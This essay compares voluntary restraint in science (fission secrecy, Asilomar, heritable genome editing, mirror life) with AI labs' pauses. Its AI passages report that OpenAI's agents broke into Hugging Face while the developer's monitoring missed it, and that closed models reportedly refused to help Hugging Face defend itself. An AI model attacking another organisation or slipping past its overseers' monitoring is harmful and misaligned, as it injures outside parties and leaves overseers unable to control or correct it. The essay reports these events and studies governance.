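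Publicity could likewise lead AI companies to reveal less about incidents. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the break-in over six days, and they published a 91-page report. Platformer pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to make so much public, and the report revived the controversy. The risk that another company will disclose less as a result is a good argument for making such disclosure compulsory.

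### Chilling effect or agreed restraint?

Motives are hard to observe, and people with mixed motives may not know their own well. It is easier to check what researchers gave up and how. The influenza researchers of 2012 and the people Kempner studied were both under political pressure, but they behaved very differently.

| | Researchers attacked in 2003 | Influenza researchers in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
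| What did they give up? | Whatever might attract critics | Specified experiments with H5N1 |
| Whom did they tell? | Often nobody outside their team or the NIH | The public, in a signed letter |
| Did others stop too? | Each decided separately | The leading laboratories stopped together |
| How would it end? | No agreed end | After 60 days, later extended |

A chilling effect drives out the researchers who are most easily frightened or least able to continue without a grant, and they may not be the ones doing the most dangerous work. The critics in 2003 objected to grants they considered immoral or a waste of money, not to dangerous experiments. If threats drive a cautious virologist out of seasonal influenza research while a more stubborn colleague keeps making bird flu transmissible, the field loses useful work and becomes hardly any safer.

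Scholars who keep quiet to avoid dismissal have not agreed to a restriction, even if the people pressing for their dismissal sincerely want to prevent harm. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys of American, British and Canadian academics in which 9% to 25% supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings, as did 43% of PhD students.

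### Are AI warnings advertising?

When an AI company warns that its models could become too powerful to control, it also tells customers and investors that the models are powerful. Some critics think companies give these warnings for that reason. In April, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model could find flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. This was alarming, but it would also have interested anyone who wanted to buy a very good security tool. Altman mixed alarm with promotion in late July. Shortly before ABC7 reported his remark about slowing down, it ran a headline in which he claimed that the AI singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow, had arrived and was "awesome for the world".

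Other critics suspect a political motive more than a commercial one. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* dismissed Amodei's plan to pace AI as unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of the technology.

The break-in showed how easily a company can turn bad news to its advantage. The best example was the victim, Hugging Face, which promotes AI models that anyone can download. The company said closed American models had refused to help with its defence, so it had used a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, GLM-5.2 only helped to analyse the records after the attack had succeeded. But one social media user quoted by The AI Daily Brief said it had "just saved Hugging Face from OpenAI's strongest model".

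The same post gave the main reply to the marketing theory, which is that OpenAI would not invent an incident that forced it to pause training. The blogger added, though, that OpenAI might have needed to pause for technical reasons and then presented the pause as caution. There is stronger evidence that the incident was real. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, and outside researchers later examined what had happened.

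But an incident can be real and still be good publicity. The more plausible version of the marketing theory is that companies believe their warnings and choose to emphasise the ones that flatter their products. Separating two kinds of warning helps test this. A warning that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking describes an ability that some customers want. Few businesses, though, would want a model on their systems if its developer disclosed that it had attacked another company and that the developer's monitoring had missed it. OpenAI's disclosure in July contained some of both, though the second was hard to miss.

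Warnings have also hurt the companies that issued them. Anthropic's announcement in April pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for new models, Axios reported, and two months later the government made Anthropic withdraw two of them. Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that OpenAI was planning to delay its stock market listing in September, as both chief executives urged a slowdown. A company can delay a listing for many reasons, but a delay would be surprising if the warnings were meant to sell shares. Anthropic's share filing also barely mentions human extinction, although it was written for investors and would have said more about extinction if the subject attracted them.

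Critics accused the virologist Ron Fouchier of stressing how dangerous his bird flu virus was when he announced it, then playing the danger down. Someone who warns mainly for publicity can also be expected to back away from the warning when governments begin to act. Amodei has so far done the opposite. He called for a slower pace in September, and after Trump had rejected this, he proposed a law that would limit his own company. The law hasn't passed, so he has not yet had to choose between acting on his warning and protecting his business.

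Sales data could provide better evidence by showing whether customers buy more after a warning about a model's abilities and less after one about a loss of control. Researchers could also show business customers the same product with and without a warning and ask how much they would pay for it. Internal messages would be the most revealing, especially if they showed marketing staff choosing which dangers to publicise, or executives delaying a disclosure because they expected it to hurt sales.

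## When have scientists' own restrictions held?

Nuclear physicists in 1939, molecular biologists in 1974, genome editors in 2015 and synthetic biologists in 2024 all asked colleagues to hold back before any law required it. The physicists' first attempt collapsed within weeks, and the genome editors' ended when edited twins were born. The others held, but in each case a government or funder took over much of the enforcement within about two years.

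The historians of science Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser write in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology) that voluntary moratoria have "rarely, if ever, proven sufficient". That is fair if the aim is permanent control, but many of the scientists involved only wanted a temporary delay, and some of them achieved one.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, these might split further atoms in a chain reaction, releasing enough energy for a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard took the idea to him.

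Szilard's plan, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, let physicists keep the credit for their discoveries. They would still send papers to journals, so there would be a record of who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to go along with the majority, and in March he asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

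Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They knew of the plan mostly from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they doubted that everyone would comply. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken press report suggesting that Americans had already published the main result. Fermi might have persuaded them, but he didn't mention secrecy when he wrote to Joliot about his experiments in February.

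The Columbia physicists had delayed their papers for about three weeks when Joliot's answer came, and they then published too. Later in April the French reported that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A second attempt, in 1940, went better. The US government would not help, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. He also asked Fermi to keep secret his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which showed that carbon was a good material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that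 they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. They did not see what their work had to do with fission, so they were not deliberately defying colleagues who wanted such research withheld. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send him any paper on fission. Within weeks a committee of physicists was deciding which American fission papers the journals could print. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and a note crediting the writers' public spirit.

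The Manhattan Project replaced this arrangement with military secrecy in 1942. By then self-censorship had spread well beyond fission. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so much new research was secret.

The physicists stopped publishing but kept working, which slowed their enemies without slowing their own work on the bomb. However, Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission had dried up and took this as confirmation of their suspicions, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser in *We've Been Here Before*.

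### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed a plan to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The ten included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique.

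David Baltimore of MIT recalled that the group sketched some simple scenarios and found them frightening enough that, for certain experiments, "we didn't want to see them done at all". No breach of the moratorium is known.

In February 1975 Berg and his colleagues held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed to replace most of the moratorium with safety rules. Experiments that seemed riskier would need stricter containment, and the most dangerous ones would stay off limits. The NIH based its June 1976 guidelines on these recommendations, so the voluntary phase lasted just under two years.

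In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, broke the rules by using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and started again with approved material. The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the next few years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe.

### Was Asilomar too narrow?

Almost everyone at Asilomar worked in the life sciences. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The organisers did not include possible abuses of the technique or whether anyone should alter human genes. Critics therefore think the biologists settled the question of safety before anyone else could ask whether the experiments were desirable.

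Even on safety, the conference began to set guidelines only after lawyers raised the subject of liability, according to the historian Luis Campos, interviewed for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026).

The following year, people who lived near the laboratories had a say in the rules. On the evening the NIH released its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A city review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban on the research if it could not agree on rules. The board accepted the research but went further than the NIH by calling for a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. The city council unanimously adopted the board's proposals in February 1977.

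Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that this process built public trust and helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The city already had Harvard and MIT, so it might have become one anyway, but the rules didn't prevent it. The board's work also undermines the claim that outsiders would have stopped research they didn't understand.

There is still a good case for how Asilomar began. In 1974 hardly anyone outside the field knew enough to raise the alarm, and a conference that had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human genes would probably have ended after a few days without any agreement. Berg later argued that scientists at public institutions should act early, because it will be too late once companies dominate a field. If he was right, AI researchers missed their best opportunity years ago, before companies dominated theirs.

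The strongest criticism is that Asilomar is not a complete model. The biologists started the process well, but their rules needed the NIH's money and the city's inspectors to back them. AI researchers at a conference might likewise agree on which training runs to defer, but they could not claim to have consulted everyone the runs might affect.

### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2019

CRISPR, a method that scientists adapted for editing genes in 2012, made it much easier to change the DNA of human embryos. Children born from edited embryos could pass the changes on to their descendants. In March 2015 two groups of scientists published calls for restraint. One wanted a voluntary moratorium on editing the human germ line, while the other strongly discouraged clinical use but not laboratory research. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, helped lead the second group, which also included Berg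 and Baltimore.

In December 2015 an international summit called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. It did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that clinical trials of embryo editing might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions, if there was no reasonable alternative.

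In November 2018, news emerged that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that the girls had been born. He had cited the 2017 report in support, although his experiment plainly did not meet its conditions, since there are simpler and safer ways to prevent HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public.

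A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Congress has blocked trials of edited embryos in the United States indirectly since the end of 2015, by barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for them. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed that governments pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Berg signed this call, but Doudna did not. Governments did not make the joint pledge, so differing national laws replaced the voluntary restraint.

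Many laboratories had the tools, but only one is known to have used them to produce children before 2019. That restraint succeeded as an effort to change what most scientists did, but it did not meet the scientists' own goal that nobody do it.

### Mirror life since 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins and DNA from only one of each pair. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite forms throughout.

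In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. That year the foundation awarded $3 million to a team that hoped to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

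No immunologist had been in the room. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, funded by a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, began to study what would happen if a mirror bacterium escaped. In 2022 he told the microbiologist David Relman about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman hoped so too and consulted ecologists and immunologists, but nobody could reassure him. Immune cells recognise pathogens largely by the shape of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through soil, crops, animals and people with little to stop it.

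In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should not pay for attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They did not seek to restrict the simpler mirror molecules that might become medicines.

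Some of the 38 gave up their ambitions. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared the 2019 grant, and she and the biochemist Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life. Glass felt ill as he realised where 20 years of his work on synthetic cells could lead. Such changes of mind are rare in the disputes over virology and AI. It probably helped that these researchers could keep most of their work and had little to gain from a mirror bacterium, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. A virologist who thinks enhanced viruses help prevent pandemics has a much harder choice about whether to support restrictions.

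BBC Science Focus reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to build mirror life now. Some major foundations have refused to fund it, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror life. British authorities have been more cautious about restrictions. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

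At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants endorsed a statement against creating mirror life. This is weak evidence of a consensus, because each of the 27 statements needed support from only 10% of attendees (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*).

Some scientists doubt that the danger is real. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that mirror versions of short protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Experiments on mirror molecules could settle parts of this dispute. But the most direct test would require creating the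 organism that people want to prevent, so the ban might last indefinitely even if the fear is mistaken.

Researchers also disagree about where to stop. Adamala would stop short of building a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop a mirror ribosome because it could make medically useful proteins more efficiently. Zhu (2025) pointed out that dozens of groups, including some at drug companies, have studied mirror molecules for three decades. If governments stopped the ribosome work too, researchers would have to give up much more while they waited, and the agreement might not hold.

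Several supporters want firmer rules before anyone creates mirror life. Some of the people behind the 2024 call wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough." In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. They see little use in waiting for an accident to prompt action, because the first successful experiment could be impossible to contain.

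### Six conditions

These histories suggest six conditions that might help a restriction hold:

- **Few capable groups:** only a handful of laboratories or companies could do the work.
- **Low cost of waiting:** the people holding back lose little by it.
- **Clear line:** they can tell what they must not do.
- **Agreed end:** they know what would lift the restriction and who decides.
- **Outside enforcement:** a funder, journal or government can punish or block a breach.
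- **Leaders with something to lose:** the people who ask for restraint would have to give up work of their own.

The table adds the influenza researchers' pause and OpenAI's two pauses. Its scores describe each restriction during its voluntary phase.

| Case | Few capable groups | Low cost of waiting | Clear line | Agreed end | Outside enforcement | Leaders with something to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
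| Fission, 1939 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Collapsed in about three weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Held until the government took over in 1942 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Held until federal guidelines in 1976 |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Held for a year |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | One known breach, in 2018 |
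| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No known breach so far |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Held for two weeks, then for 11 days |

Several of these scores are open to dispute. In March 1939 only groups in Paris and at Columbia were making the crucial measurement. That would justify a "yes" for having few capable groups, but laboratories in other countries could soon have repeated the work. Breit's committee gets a "yes" for having a clear line because authors no longer had to judge which papers were sensitive. Enforcement was only partial, since editors could refuse to print a paper but could not stop an experiment.

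Most scientists and patients lost little by waiting to edit embryos, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by testing embryos. But someone who wanted to be first, like He Jiankui, would have given up a place in history by waiting. An average score for how much people lose under a restriction therefore misses the person most likely to break it.

The influenza pause had an agreed end only if we accept that the signatories could decide when it ended. OpenAI is rated "yes" on the criterion of few capable groups, but this made little difference because its rivals never joined. Its "no" on low cost of waiting relies on the company's own account, and might be changed to "partly" because the pauses were short.

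### Which conditions matter most?

Whether a restriction's leaders had something to lose best separates the successes from the failures. All five restrictions that held score "yes" on this factor, and the two that failed score "partly". But anyone scoring these cases already knows how they ended, which could bias the scores. Szilard was also holding back his own results in 1939, so a generous judge could score that attempt "yes", and the pattern would no longer hold.

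The fission letters are better evidence than the scores because they show why people agreed or refused. Joliot's team distrusted a request from people it considered marginal, and a request from leading physicists might have changed its mind. Colleagues also have less reason to suspect a trick if a prominent researcher has already delayed an important experiment, which would help to solve an assurance problem.

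A restriction can hold even when many groups are able to do the research. Recombinant DNA experiments needed only ordinary laboratory equipment, and the moratorium on them still held. Perhaps this was because the biologists asked for so little. They deferred certain experiments for what turned out to be months, with a conference already planned, and could do related work in the meantime. The number of capable groups probably matters more when a restriction has to last for years, since someone is more likely to lose patience when more laboratories are involved.

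Whether a restriction succeeds also depends on how much harm one breach could do. The twins' birth was a serious wrong, but the next scientist could still be stopped. If a mirror bacterium escaped, it might be impossible to contain. Some people fear that a single AI company could, by automating its research, set off a process that nobody can stop. A restriction that 99 out of 100 laboratories respect would be a success for embryo editing, but possibly a disaster for mirror bacteria or AI.

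AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked at cases where people held back from a technology despite very large potential benefits. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises its studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody used one to test a Covid-19 vaccine until several had already won approval by the usual route.

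Most of the harm from waiting fell on the people who died, and it isn't clear that a drug company would have gained much by moving faster. A company that defied the medical regulators would also have risked its whole business. So the idea that waiting has to do little harm needs qualifying, because restraint can hold despite enormous harm to society if the people able to break it would gain little and lose a lot. Frontier AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, because they can sell a better model as soon as it is ready and no American law punishes them for moving fast. The example also shows that a restriction can hold when it shouldn't.

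Geoengineering fits the six conditions badly. For years climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet with reflective particles as taboo. The taboo had no written agreement, end date or law behind it. In 2006 the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Eminent scientists can apparently end a restriction as easily as lead one. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo could work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

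### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection of them, mostly involving governments and armies. Countries considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

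Maas thinks such cases are easy to miss. People remember the weapons that armies built, while a project that someone quietly dropped may leave only a footnote. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both biases would make self-restraint look rarer than it is, and other cases may have left no record at all.

The opposite mistake is to credit people with resisting something they did not want. High costs helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. In the early 1990s the US military dropped a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing. That slowed some AI research, but caution was not the reason. A list of abandoned technologies also can't show how often restraint succeeds without a matching list of failed attempts at restraint.

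To avoid this mistake, we can ask whether anyone had the money, the skill and a definite plan to do the work. The influenza researchers and OpenAI clearly did, and so did the physicists of 1940. Mirror life is a borderline case. Adamala and her colleagues had a plan and a grant, but according to the 2024 call, the first mirror organism was at least ten years away. Two years without a breach is therefore weak evidence that the restriction will hold once somebody can build one.

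Maas also noticed that developers give up a technology more easily when the work takes many years, the payoff is uncertain and there is nothing to sell along the way. Mirror bacteria fit this description fairly well, though mirror molecules may become profitable first. AI does not fit it at all, since companies sell each model while they train the next. That could be a seventh condition, but adding it would increase the number of explanations that fit the cases equally well. There are already many, because six conditions with three possible scores each allow 729 ways to fill in a row of the table, and the table has only seven rows.

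The results column also includes only the breaches that became public. He Jiankui wanted recognition, and had registered his trial and prepared videos to announce it. A scientist who didn't want recognition might have broken the recombinant DNA or bird flu moratorium without anyone finding out. Hidden breaches are less of a concern for the fission physicists, because their restriction was on publishing, which can't be done in secret.
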